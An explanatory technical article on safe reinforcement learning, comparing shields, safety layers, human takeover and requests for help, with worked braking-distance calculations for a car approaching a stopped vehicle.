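# Shields, Human Takeover and Requests for Help in Reinforcement Learning

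## Why learning by trial and error is dangerous, and four ways to limit it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each moment the agent is in some state, chooses an action, and receives a reward, which is a number scoring the immediate result. The agent is not told which action is right, so it has to find good behaviour by trying actions and comparing their results. In a video game this uses only computer time, but an agent learning to drive a car would try some actions that end in a collision.

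For a driving agent, the state covers the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distances to the vehicles around it. The actions are steering, throttle and brake. A designer might give a small positive reward for each metre of progress and a large negative one for a crash. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, usually written π. The agent learns by changing this rule to increase its total reward.

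Researchers describe this setting as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. The agent's aim then fits in one line:

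find the policy π that maximises E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discounted sum inside the brackets is the return. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following that policy from that state, and the value function gives this value for every state. Many agents learn by estimating values and then favouring actions that lead to high-value states.

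At first these estimates are useless, so the agent must explore by trying actions whose value is still uncertain. A common rule is to choose the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. If ε is 1% and the agent makes ten decisions a second, it takes a random action about every ten seconds. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024), a survey of the field, points out that such rules take no account of risk. They can cause many catastrophic failures during learning, and more afterwards if the random actions continue. Bista (2026) observes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to find out what works.

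### Copying a teacher instead

One way to avoid exploring is imitation learning, which copies someone who can already do the task. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a computer records pairs of states and actions while a person drives, and a learning program fits a policy that predicts the person's action from the state. No untrained agent controls the car during this process. When the learned policy drives, however, it may drift slightly toward the kerb, into a state the person never demonstrated. Its predictions are worse there, so it drifts further. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the standard term, covariate shift, for this difference between the states the policy learned on and those it meets in use.

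*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a copy's mistakes can compound. If the copy errs with probability ε in the states the teacher visits, and a task lasts T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, the copy's total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε. This is because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and spoil all the steps that remain. For example, one minute of driving at ten decisions a second is 600 steps. At one error in a thousand, isolated mistakes would add a loss of 0.6 on average, while the compounding bound is 360. That bound is a worst case, and mistakes do less damage in many tasks.

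Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the copy drive, has the expert label each state it reaches with the right action, and retrains the copy on all the data collected so far. The copy's shortfall relative to the expert now grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to it if the expert acts from then on. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. But no expert can recover from a crash, and DAgger risks one while collecting data because a half-trained copy is driving.

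Continuous actions such as steering and braking make imitation harder. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that on some tasks, any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert makes larger errors in use than on the training data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even when the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth in error, and so can plain cloning if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable, though, there are tasks that no method can learn safely from demonstrations alone. A recent survey, *Physical AI* (2026), concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee success in use.

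So copying gives a much safer start than random actions, but no guarantee. Any later improvement by reinforcement learning also brings the exploration back.

### A penalty comes after the crash

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) defines a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Hitting a pedestrian while learning to drive is catastrophic in this sense, whereas driving too slowly is merely bad.

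The obvious precaution is to attach an enormous penalty to it. To see why this fails, take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stopped vehicle, with no room to steer around it. Full braking takes 6 m/s off its speed every second, so the car comes to rest after 20/6 = 3.3 seconds. Its average speed over that time is 10 m/s, and the stopping distance is therefore

v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

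If an agent that has never crashed drives this car, its value estimates come from the rewards it has received, which do not include the crash penalty. It therefore makes no difference whether the designer set that penalty at 100 or a million. Saunders and colleagues make the general point that an agent without prior knowledge or a model of its environment will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result.

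One crash may not be enough either. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, note that the agent must violate a constraint often enough for the bad effect to spread back through its value estimates. The car makes ten decisions a second and covers 2 m per decision. Suppose it holds its speed and uses the simplest kind of learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each state and updates it from the estimate of the next state as the car moves. The first crash lowers only the value of the state 2 m from impact, and the second lowers the value at 4 m. The penalty reaches the last chance to brake, at 34 m, on the seventeenth crash. Agents that replay stored experience, or that generalise between similar states, need fewer crashes but still need some.

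Discounting makes matters worse. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds when each step lasts a tenth of a second. Braking from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds. An agent with that discount factor gives less than half weight to a crash seventeen steps ahead. A designer can fix this by raising the discount factor, but that does not prevent the first crash. The agent may also keep crashing after that. In Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues, agents penalised for catastrophes never stopped causing them.

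A more careful designer might leave danger out of the reward and treat it as a separate cost with an upper limit, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process. If the limit applies to the expected total cost, the agent can satisfy it and still crash in some fraction of its drives. Dalal and colleagues set aside an earlier method because it met its constraints only on average. They require every limit to hold in every state the agent visits, both during and after training.

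In all these cases, the agent lacks information that it cannot safely collect for itself. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez state that avoiding every undesirable outcome is impossible without some outside knowledge of the environment. One source is a simulator, where the agent can crash repeatedly without harm. Saunders and colleagues object that nobody can simulate people accurately enough for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. The other sources are a rule or a model prepared in advance, and a person who is present.

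### Some crashes begin long before impact

Outside knowledge also has to arrive in time. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can avert it by changing course just beforehand. In the video game Pong, for example, they declared the bottom of the screen off limits. Entering that area is locally avoidable because the paddle can always move up at the last moment. Losing a point is not, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, leaving no move that saves the point by the time the ball is near the edge. They confined their experiments to locally avoidable catastrophes so that the human overseer needed only to recognise imminent trouble, not to be skilled at the game. They add that driving involves both kinds of catastrophe.

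In the car example, the same accident can be of either kind, depending on speed. At 5 m/s the stopping distance is 2.1 m, so a driver can avert the crash almost until contact. At 20 m/s, full braking from 34 m away stops the car with 0.7 m to spare. If braking starts one decision later, at 32 m, the car hits the stopped vehicle at 4 m/s, and if it starts at 20 m, the impact speed is 12.6 m/s. At 32 m the collision is already certain, even though the road immediately ahead is still clear. A safeguard that checked only whether the next action causes contact would approve every action at that point, including full throttle.

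Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the same argument in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, using the example of a car heading for a cliff. Something has to slow the car long before it reaches the edge, when no sensor could yet detect a fall. The car must therefore stay out of every state from which it can no longer avoid falling, as well as those in which it is already falling. Working out which states these are requires a model of how the car and its surroundings behave.

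Dalal and colleagues have a more modest aim. They acknowledge that the general problem may be intractable, and consider only physical systems in which adjusting the action for one step, or a few, is enough. To allow for inertia, they set the limit short of the real danger. A small margin is reasonable for a slow robot arm, but the car at 20 m/s needs at least 33.3 m, and the margin has to grow with the square of the speed.

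### Four mechanisms and three questions

The safeguards in this field differ in who notices the danger, who supplies the safer action, and who decides that a human is needed.

A shield is a program that uses a model of the environment to block or replace actions that could lead to a forbidden state. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before learning starts, from a written specification of what must never happen and a coarse model of how the environment can respond. Their shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces the agent's choice only when it is unsafe. For the car, the rule would forbid any action that leaves the gap shorter than the stopping distance.

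A safety layer corrects the continuous actions a policy chooses, such as braking force, before the agent carries them out. Dalal and colleagues' version predicts how an action will change a measured quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle, and picks the action closest to the agent's own choice that keeps this quantity within its limit. If the agent chooses to brake too gently, the layer increases the braking force just enough to keep a safe distance.

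Takeover requires a supervisor, a person who watches the agent and takes control for a period without waiting for a request. In a request for help, the agent chooses when to hand over control to a helper or ask them a question, and the helper need not have been watching. Papers call takeover human-gated and requests agent-gated or robot-gated, depending on who decides when the person steps in. The distinction is older than the current methods, since Alshiekh and colleagues already sort earlier work on teacher advice by whether the learner or the teacher decides when advice is needed.

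| Mechanism | Who notices the danger | Who supplies the safer action | Who decides that a human is needed | Human at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | The program, using its model | The program | Nobody | No; people write the rule beforehand |
| Safety layer | A predictor of the measured quantity | A calculation | Nobody | No; people set the limits beforehand |
| Takeover | The supervisor | The supervisor | The supervisor | Yes, watching all the time |
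| Request for help | The agent | The helper | The agent | Yes, on call |

One formula covers all four whenever the correction takes the form of an action. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, wrote it for human takeover, and it carries over unchanged:

executed action = I × (safer action) + (1 − I) × (proposed action)

The proposed action is what the agent chose, and the executed action is what the car does. I is 1 when the proposed action is corrected and 0 otherwise, so the car carries out either the proposal or the correction, never a blend. If the agent proposes to brake at 1 m/s² with 34 m to go and a supervisor brakes at 6 m/s², then I is 1 and the car brakes at 6 m/s². A shield that offers a list of safe actions acts before the agent chooses, so I stays at 0. The mechanisms differ in what sets I. Each can leave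 I at 0 when a correction is needed, which lets the crash happen, or set it to 1 unnecessarily, which wastes somebody's effort or keeps the agent from practising something harmless.

Shields and safety layers need people only beforehand, while takeover and requests for help need them at run time. A supervisor who may have to take over must pay attention throughout, and the car moves another 2 m for every tenth of a second the supervisor takes to react. A helper is free until the agent calls, but then has to understand a situation already under way. A person who blocks individual actions must also pay attention throughout at first, but Saunders and colleagues train a classifier, the Blocker, on that person's decisions, and the person can leave once the Blocker takes over.

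Preparing everything beforehand means that nobody has to watch the agent, but someone must foresee the danger well enough to write it down. Saunders and colleagues doubt that hand-written rules can cope with complex settings in which accidents take many forms. Software has begun to do some of this work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program generates the model of the environment automatically and computes the shield once, before training, so the user mainly has to name the forbidden outcome and choose a threshold. It does this for small grid worlds with lava or a pursuer to avoid, which are much easier to model than a road.

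A person supervising the agent as it runs can respond to dangers that nobody wrote down. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say that human override results in zero violations, assuming the human always supplies the right action, but they expect it to take too much human time to be practical in complex environments.

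## Shields that block unsafe actions

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by turning the safety specification and the coarse model of the environment into a game and solving it to determine which actions are safe.

### The specification and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues write the specification in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators such as G, for "at every step from now on", and X, for "at the next step". For a car approaching a stopped vehicle, the specification could be as short as

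G(gap > 0),

which means that the car never touches the vehicle ahead. Their own worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Whenever the controller opens or closes the inlet valve, it must also leave the valve that way for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The valve rule links several moments in time, which a plain list of forbidden water levels could not do.

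Formally, a safety specification is one where every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing that happens later can undo it. "The car never crashes" is a safety specification, but "the car eventually arrives" is not, because no matter how many steps have passed, the car might still arrive later.

The model can be much simpler than the real environment. The tank model has an outflow of between 0 and 1 litre per second, and an inflow of between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent is meant to learn. But the model must allow for everything the real environment might do, because the guarantee no longer holds if it omits an event that does happen. Including events that never happen only makes the shield block some actions needlessly.

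### Computing the winning region

The game has two players, the environment and the system. In each round, the environment picks the next observation from those the model allows, and the system picks an action. The system wins if play never reaches a forbidden state. The game treats the environment as an opponent, even when it is something like a road, in order to cover the worst case. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

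A program finds this region by elimination:

W₀ = all states that do not violate the specification

Wₖ₊₁ = all states in Wₖ with at least one action that is sure to lead to a state in Wₖ

Each round removes the states from which every action might lead out of the current set. This can leave other states with no action that is sure to stay in the set, so the program repeats the step until a round removes nothing. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review partly by the same researchers, describes the calculation instead as growing a set of dangerous states, and gives a running time proportional to the size of the game graph.

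The car from the previous section approaches a stopped vehicle at 20 m/s, makes ten decisions a second and can brake at 6 m/s². The first round removes every state in which the car would hit the vehicle within a tenth of a second even under full braking. At this speed, these are the states with a gap below 1.97 m. The boundary moves out to 17.0 m after ten rounds, 28.0 m after twenty and 33.3 m after 34. It moves no further because a braking car has stopped by then, so the boundary now equals the stopping distance, although the specification prohibits only contact.

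An action is safe if the car can still stop after taking it for one step:

| Action | Distance covered in 0.1 s | Speed afterwards | Stopping distance from there | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.01 m | 20.2 m/s | 34.0 m | 36.0 m |
| Coast | 2.00 m | 20.0 m/s | 33.3 m | 35.3 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 1.97 m | 19.4 m/s | 31.4 m | 33.3 m |

With a gap of 36.5 m, the shield lets the agent accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the gap is 34.5 m, the speed is 20.2 m/s, and the shield allows only full braking out of the three actions. Switching so quickly from accelerating to full braking would make the ride unpleasant, but the shield does not prevent it because the specification does not include comfort.

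Gaps and speeds vary continuously, so a table of states has to round them in the cautious direction. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a formula instead. In their introductory example, a train at position x must stop before a point e, and its controller may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

where v is the speed, T the longest time between decisions, A the acceleration and B the braking rate. With the car's figures, the terms after x add up to 36.0 m, as in the first row of the table. An expert proves, with the help of software that checks each step, that a train which starts with enough room to stop will always keep enough. The proof covers every speed and position at once.

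### Before or after the agent's choice

Before each choice, a preemptive shield gives the agent a list of the actions that are sure to stay in the winning region, and the agent picks from that list. At a gap of 35.5 m, the car's list would contain coasting and braking. Könighofer and colleagues note that several common learning algorithms already have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Other algorithms may be hard to adapt.

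A post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen, executes it if it is safe, and otherwise substitutes a safe one. This works even for a policy that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked safe one. The shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. How often it does depends partly on which action the learner gets credit for, which a later section discusses.

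In principle, neither placement of the shield prevents learning. Alshiekh and colleagues show that the environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary ones also converges here. This holds only if the way the shield chooses replacement actions doesn't change over time.

Both kinds of shield also satisfy minimum interference, meaning they block an action only if it could endanger safety according to the model. The proof is that for any blocked action, we can construct an environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, where taking the action creates some chance of a violation that no later choice can remove. A shield that allowed the action therefore could not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

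A shield's interference is thus minimal only relative to its model of the environment. The water-tank shield does not let the valve open when the level is above 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if nobody draws water. If people draw water steadily, much of this caution is unnecessary, but the shield still applies it because the model allows for zero outflow.

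The 2017 paper tested shields on a small driving task. A car moved 3 pixels per step around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel world, choosing among eight headings, and the specification forbade hitting a wall. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall. Computing the shield took two seconds. The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In one of the paper's grid worlds, an unshielded agent with a large penalty for unsafe actions never matched the shielded agent's reward. These are early demonstrations. The driving task had no other traffic, and the grid-world shields used exact models.

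### Allowing some risk

Sometimes no action is safe in the strict sense. A driver cannot rule out brake failure or another car swerving across the road. If the model allows a fatal event at every step, the elimination removes every state and no strict shield exists.

A probabilistic shield tolerates some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of action a in state s as

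risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of a violation from s′ within h − 1 steps)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and h is the horizon, the number of steps the shield looks ahead. The second factor assumes that the agent behaves as safely as it can afterwards. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold.

An absolute risk threshold can leave the agent with no action at all. Comparing the actions with one another avoids this, and Jansen and colleagues proposed shields that do so in 2020. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) describes these shields as comparing actions by their probability of reaching unsafe states. The safest available action is an obvious benchmark. Suppose braking carries a 2% risk of a crash, coasting 2.5% and accelerating 9%. A threshold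 of 1% rules out all three, while a rule that allows any action within one percentage point of the safest permits braking and coasting. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) applies an absolute threshold of 5% and compares actions only when none meets it.

How well a shield works depends heavily on its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. Könighofer and colleagues explain that designers usually limit the horizon because an event with a small chance of happening at every step will eventually happen with near certainty. Brorholt and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon on a task where the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The road with the higher reward carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took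 that road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe. In another task, where an agent collects rewards near a gravity well, raising the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

Small allowed risks also add up. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that should have at most a 10% chance of failing within four steps, so the agent can take a particular risky action only once. A shield that assesses each decision separately allows the action every time, because the future risk would stay within the limit if the agent behaved safely afterwards. The agent can therefore repeat the action at every step and exceed the overall limit. Similarly, if a driving agent made 600 decisions a minute, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand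 risk of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in that minute would be 45%. A shield can keep track of the risks already taken, but Könighofer and colleagues say that such methods tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

They also ran a small experiment with a delivery drone, in which the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step. The drone learned faster and earned more reward with a shield threshold of 3% or 5% than with no shield or a shield that allowed no risk. The zero-risk shield sent the drone on a long detour around a building.

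### The premises of the safety argument

The case for a strict shield rests on five premises:

1. The specification covers everything that matters.
2. The shield receives the true state.
3. A safe action exists at the start.
4. The shield answers within the time step.
5. The model errs only on the cautious side, so that it allows for everything the environment can do.

If these assumptions hold, the conclusion follows by induction, regardless of how well the agent has learned. The first state is in the winning region, every allowed action leads to another state in that region, and every state in the region has a safe action.

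The first premise is harder to meet than it looks from the car's short formula. G(gap > 0) covers the vehicle in front but not the one behind, which may hit the car if it brakes fully. The designer can add the rear gap to the specification, but the shield then needs a model of the following driver. If the model allows that driver to be arbitrarily close and slow to react, there may be no action that is safe in both directions. Rules for simple tasks also involve such judgements. Ascari and colleagues' rules for a simulated city count stopping as safe in every state, which is reasonable on their grid but would be wrong on a motorway.

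A shield's guarantee does not cover perception. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of any state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. If the sensor overstates the car's gap by 1 m, the shield may start braking 1 m too late, and the car then hits the stopped vehicle at 3.5 m/s. The designer can subtract a known maximum error from every reading, but this margin does not help if the camera misses the vehicle entirely. Shields for partly hidden states allow only actions that can be shown to be safe despite the missing information. Computing exact policies for such problems is hard and sometimes impossible.

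The third premise fails if the shield starts too late. If it is switched on at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, no action is safe. The shield then usually falls back on full braking or the least risky action available. Full braking reduces the car's impact speed to 6.3 m/s, but the shield no longer guarantees safety. Another car cutting in can also leave no safe action, unless the model included that possibility from the start.

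A shield can respond in time more easily when the risks are calculated in advance. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding* stores the risk of every action in every state, so at run time it only has to translate the observation into a state of the model and look up the stored risks. The user writes the translation, so a mistake there breaks the second premise as well. If the shield responds one step late, the car travels another 2 m before braking and hits at up to 4.9 m/s. A designer who expects this delay can include it in the model, which raises the gap needed at 20 m/s from 33.3 m to 35.3 m.

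Storing every answer becomes impractical as the number of relevant quantities grows. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Calculating answers during the drive avoids storing a large table, but Feng and colleagues write that such methods mostly guarantee safety only over a limited horizon and usually give up precision or generality to run fast enough.

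Most recent work tries to relax the last premise, about the model. Suppose the model assumes braking at 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the car manages only 5 m/s². The true stopping distance is 40 m. The shield still allows coasting at 35.4 m, and when it then forces full braking, the car hits the stopped vehicle at about 8 m/s. The original construction doesn't handle this case. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so when the environment does something the model rules out, they count the game as won for the system.

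### Shields for uncertain models

The simplest remedy is to assume the worst case and relax that assumption as evidence comes in. Feng and colleagues build shields whose formulas contain bounds on unknown quantities, and measurements tighten these bounds while the system runs. In one of their train examples, the actual acceleration is a linear function of the commanded one, with unknown coefficients. The shield starts from the braking rate it can guarantee and allows more actions as measurements raise that rate.

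For the car, a designer might know only that the brakes achieve at least 4 m/s². The shield must then begin full braking with 50 m to go. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 5.5 m/s², the distance falls to 36.4 m. Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one, so an update cannot leave the car without a safe action. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also depends on the expert having chosen the right form of equation and the right description of the noise. If the road turns icy during the drive, an equation with fixed coefficients no longer describes the car's motion.

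In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) handle unknown probabilities by sampling each action in each state many times in a simulator and computing an interval for the probability of each outcome. The shield then assumes the worst values within these intervals. More samples make the intervals much narrower. If an action has led to no crash in 10 trials, a standard 95% interval for its crash probability reaches 31%. The upper limit falls to 3.6% after 100 trials without a crash, and to about 0.02% after 20,000. The shield's intervals have to be wider than these because they must all be right at once.

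Their shield also solves the problem of risks that add up. It tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of failure still allowed over the rest of the episode. Suppose the budget is 5% and an action is equally likely to lead to a clear road or a tight bend. The new budget might then be 1% on the road and 9% at the bend, since the average is still 5%. The shield blocks any choice whose average future budget could exceed the present one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy obeying this rule stays within the overall limit, provided the intervals contain the true probabilities.

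In experiments on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and a version of Pacman, they used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. Their shields met the required safety level wherever they could build one. A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact often missed that level with small and moderate samples. The caution of their shields lowered rewards when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to build any shield.

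The proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. Each safety estimate came from 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, and a policy that fails in one episode out of twenty would get through 15 without a failure 46% of the time. The method needs a simulator, or comparable earlier data, for every relevant action in every state. The designer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. For a car, the second option would mean knowing in advance the probability of other drivers' rarest relevant behaviour.

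Brorholt and colleagues' agent estimates transition probabilities while it learns the task, without a separate sampling phase. It knows in advance only which transitions are possible. Every 1,000 episodes, the program recomputes the shield from the data so far. In most of their five environments, this adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield built from the true probabilities. The final policies were sometimes far safer than those of an unshielded agent. In the gravity task, 3.9% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 99.2% without a shield.

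This is still much weaker than the original guarantee. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5%. The shield mostly used its fallback there because no action met the threshold. Updating the shield more often increased the share of unsafe episodes, which was 12.9% with updates every 250 episodes and 7.0% with updates every 2,000. Cautious estimates can also be misleading, an effect the paper calls counterintuitive. Familiar states look safer because the agent has more data about them, so the shield may keep the agent on a mediocre route and away from a safer one it has hardly tried.

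Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. It takes a random action in 5% of its steps, and the shield might have blocked some of these actions. When they confined exploration to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments. For a car making ten decisions a second, 5% would mean an unshielded random action every two seconds on average. That may be acceptable for a simulated ant near a predator, but in a car it brings back the danger that a shield is supposed to remove.

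Ascari and colleagues give up the model of the environment's dynamics altogether. Their agent chooses between options, which are longer manoeuvres such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". A set of rules gives the probability that each single step is safe. From these values and the agent's experience, a learned estimator (the safety critic) predicts the probability that the whole manoeuvre will be safe. The shield then adjusts how often the agent picks each option:

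new probability of option o = (old probability of o × predicted safety of o) / (sum of the same product over all options)

They tested the option shield on two simulated city maps with pedestrians. On the smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3 at each step, so late braking could fail. Compared with a shield that judged single steps, the option shield reduced violations there by 98% when the critic had been trained beforehand and by 75% when it learned along with the agent. On the larger map, a critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero, while a critic that learned during the task reduced them by 83% and 87% relative to the two baselines that also solved the task consistently. The results without prior training are the better guide for an agent that has nowhere safe to practise, because training the critic beforehand also requires experience.

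All of this assumes correct rules, error-free sensors and a ready-made set of manoeuvres. The formula also makes a dangerous option less likely but doesn't necessarily block it. If two options are equally likely and the critic rates them 90% and 10% safe, the agent still picks the less safe one 10% of the time. If the critic rates both 10% safe, their probabilities don't change.

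## Safety layers that correct steering and braking

The shield for the car chose among three actions, but real steering and braking vary continuously, so no list can contain every option. A designer could divide each control into steps, but with 100 settings for the pedals and 100 for the steering wheel, the shield would have to check 10,000 combinations ten times a second. With only a few settings, the car may drive worse. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) mentions a driving study by Wang in which an agent with three discrete actions reached its goal less often than one with continuous control, possibly because three actions were too few.

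A safety layer needs no list, because it calculates the nearest acceptable action directly.

### Finding the nearest acceptable action

Dalal and colleagues describe danger through safety signals, which are measured quantities c₁, c₂ and so on that must stay at or below limits C₁, C₂ and so on. For each signal, a small neural network g estimates from the current state how strongly each part of the action will change the signal in one step. If the policy proposes the action μ, the layer solves this problem:

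choose a to minimise ½‖a − μ‖², subject to cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)·a ≤ Cᵢ for every signal i

Here ‖a − μ‖ is the ordinary geometric distance between the executed action and the proposed one. The network can depend on the state in a complicated way, but the prediction is linear in the action. For two controls, the acceptable actions therefore lie on one side of a straight line, and the nearest one to a bad proposal is at the foot of the perpendicular. When at most one constraint forces a change, the solution takes two lines:

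λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g))

executed action = μ − λg

The numerator of λ is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, λ is 0 and the layer leaves the action unchanged. With several signals, the layer computes λ for each and corrects for the one with the largest λ.

Suppose a proposed action would put the signal 10 over the limit, and one unit of braking lowers the signal by 3 while one unit of steering to the left lowers it by 1. Then λ = 10/(3² + 1²) = 1, so the layer adds 3 units of braking and 1 of steering. The control with more effect per unit gets more of the correction. The split also depends on the units, because the layer looks for the nearest action within the limit and counts one unit of steering as the same distance as one unit of braking. Measuring steering in smaller units therefore reduces the amount of steering in the correction,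 even if the designer chose those units for reasons unrelated to safety.

Dalal and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and a single layer of 10 neurons was enough. They tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball chasing a target along a line or inside a cube, and two with a spaceship flying between walls. In ten training runs per task, the agents with the safety layer never broke a limit. Agents that instead received a penalty near the boundary broke it in a substantial share of episodes, with all six penalty zones the researchers tried.

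The count of zero violations covers only the test episodes that Dalal and colleagues ran between training episodes. It leaves out the random episodes used to collect training data for the networks, which ended whenever the agent crossed a limit. For a real system, they suggest using existing logs instead. But they also found that a network trained on less varied actions predicted the signal more accurately and protected the agent less well. Logs of careful human driving contain few hard swerves or late stops, so they may be poor training data.

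### Deriving the constraint from the physics

If the equations of motion are known, the constraint can come from them. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the standard method. The designer picks a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. It is a control barrier function if, in every state, some available control achieves

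dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. If h is a margin in metres, it may then fall no faster than h per second, so a margin of 10 m may shrink at 10 m/s and a margin of 1 m at only 1 m/s. At zero it may not shrink at all. Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the safe set.

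For many vehicles and robots, dh/dt is linear in the control, so finding the nearest acceptable control is a quadratic program, the same kind of problem that Dalal and colleagues solve. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrates the approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, with limits on the car's actuators.

For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, let h be the gap minus the stopping distance, v²/(2 × 6). At 20 m/s and a gap of 45 m,

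h = 45 − 33.3 = 11.7 m.

The gap shrinks at the car's speed v, and the stopping distance changes at va/6, where a is the acceleration. Therefore

dh/dt = −v − va/6 = −20 − 3.33a.

Accelerating at 2 m/s² would shrink the margin at 26.7 m/s and coasting at 20 m/s, while full braking would hold it constant. The rule allows 11.7 m/s, which requires

−20 − 3.33a ≥ −11.7, or a ≤ −2.5 m/s².

The layer therefore replaces the proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² with braking at 2.5 m/s². If the agent had proposed braking at 4 m/s², the layer would not have changed it.

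The two-line formula gives the same answer. The constraint is 20 + 3.33a ≤ 11.7, and at the proposed action of 2 the left side exceeds the limit by about 15, so λ = 15/3.33² = 1.35 and the executed action is 2 − 1.35 × 3.33 = −2.5. The 20 is the rate at which a coasting car loses margin. Dalal and colleagues' linear model has no such term, so it predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero. That works for their ball, whose action is its velocity, but a designer would have to add the term for a car.

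### Why the shield would have allowed all three actions

At a gap of 45 m, the discrete shield lets the agent accelerate, coast or brake, because the car could still stop after any of them. The shield requires only that h be at least 0 after the next step. The barrier rule lets h fall by at most about 10% in a tenth of a second. Both keep the car within the same set of states, but the barrier rule also limits how fast the car may approach the edge of that set.

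The function α sets this limit. The table gives the smallest gap at which each rule permits an action at 20 m/s.

| Action | Shield | Barrier, α(h) = 2h | Barrier, α(h) = h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 36.0 m | 46.7 m | 60.0 m |
| Coast | 35.3 m | 43.3 m | 53.3 m |
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 34.5 m | 39.2 m | 45.0 m |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 33.3 m | 33.3 m |
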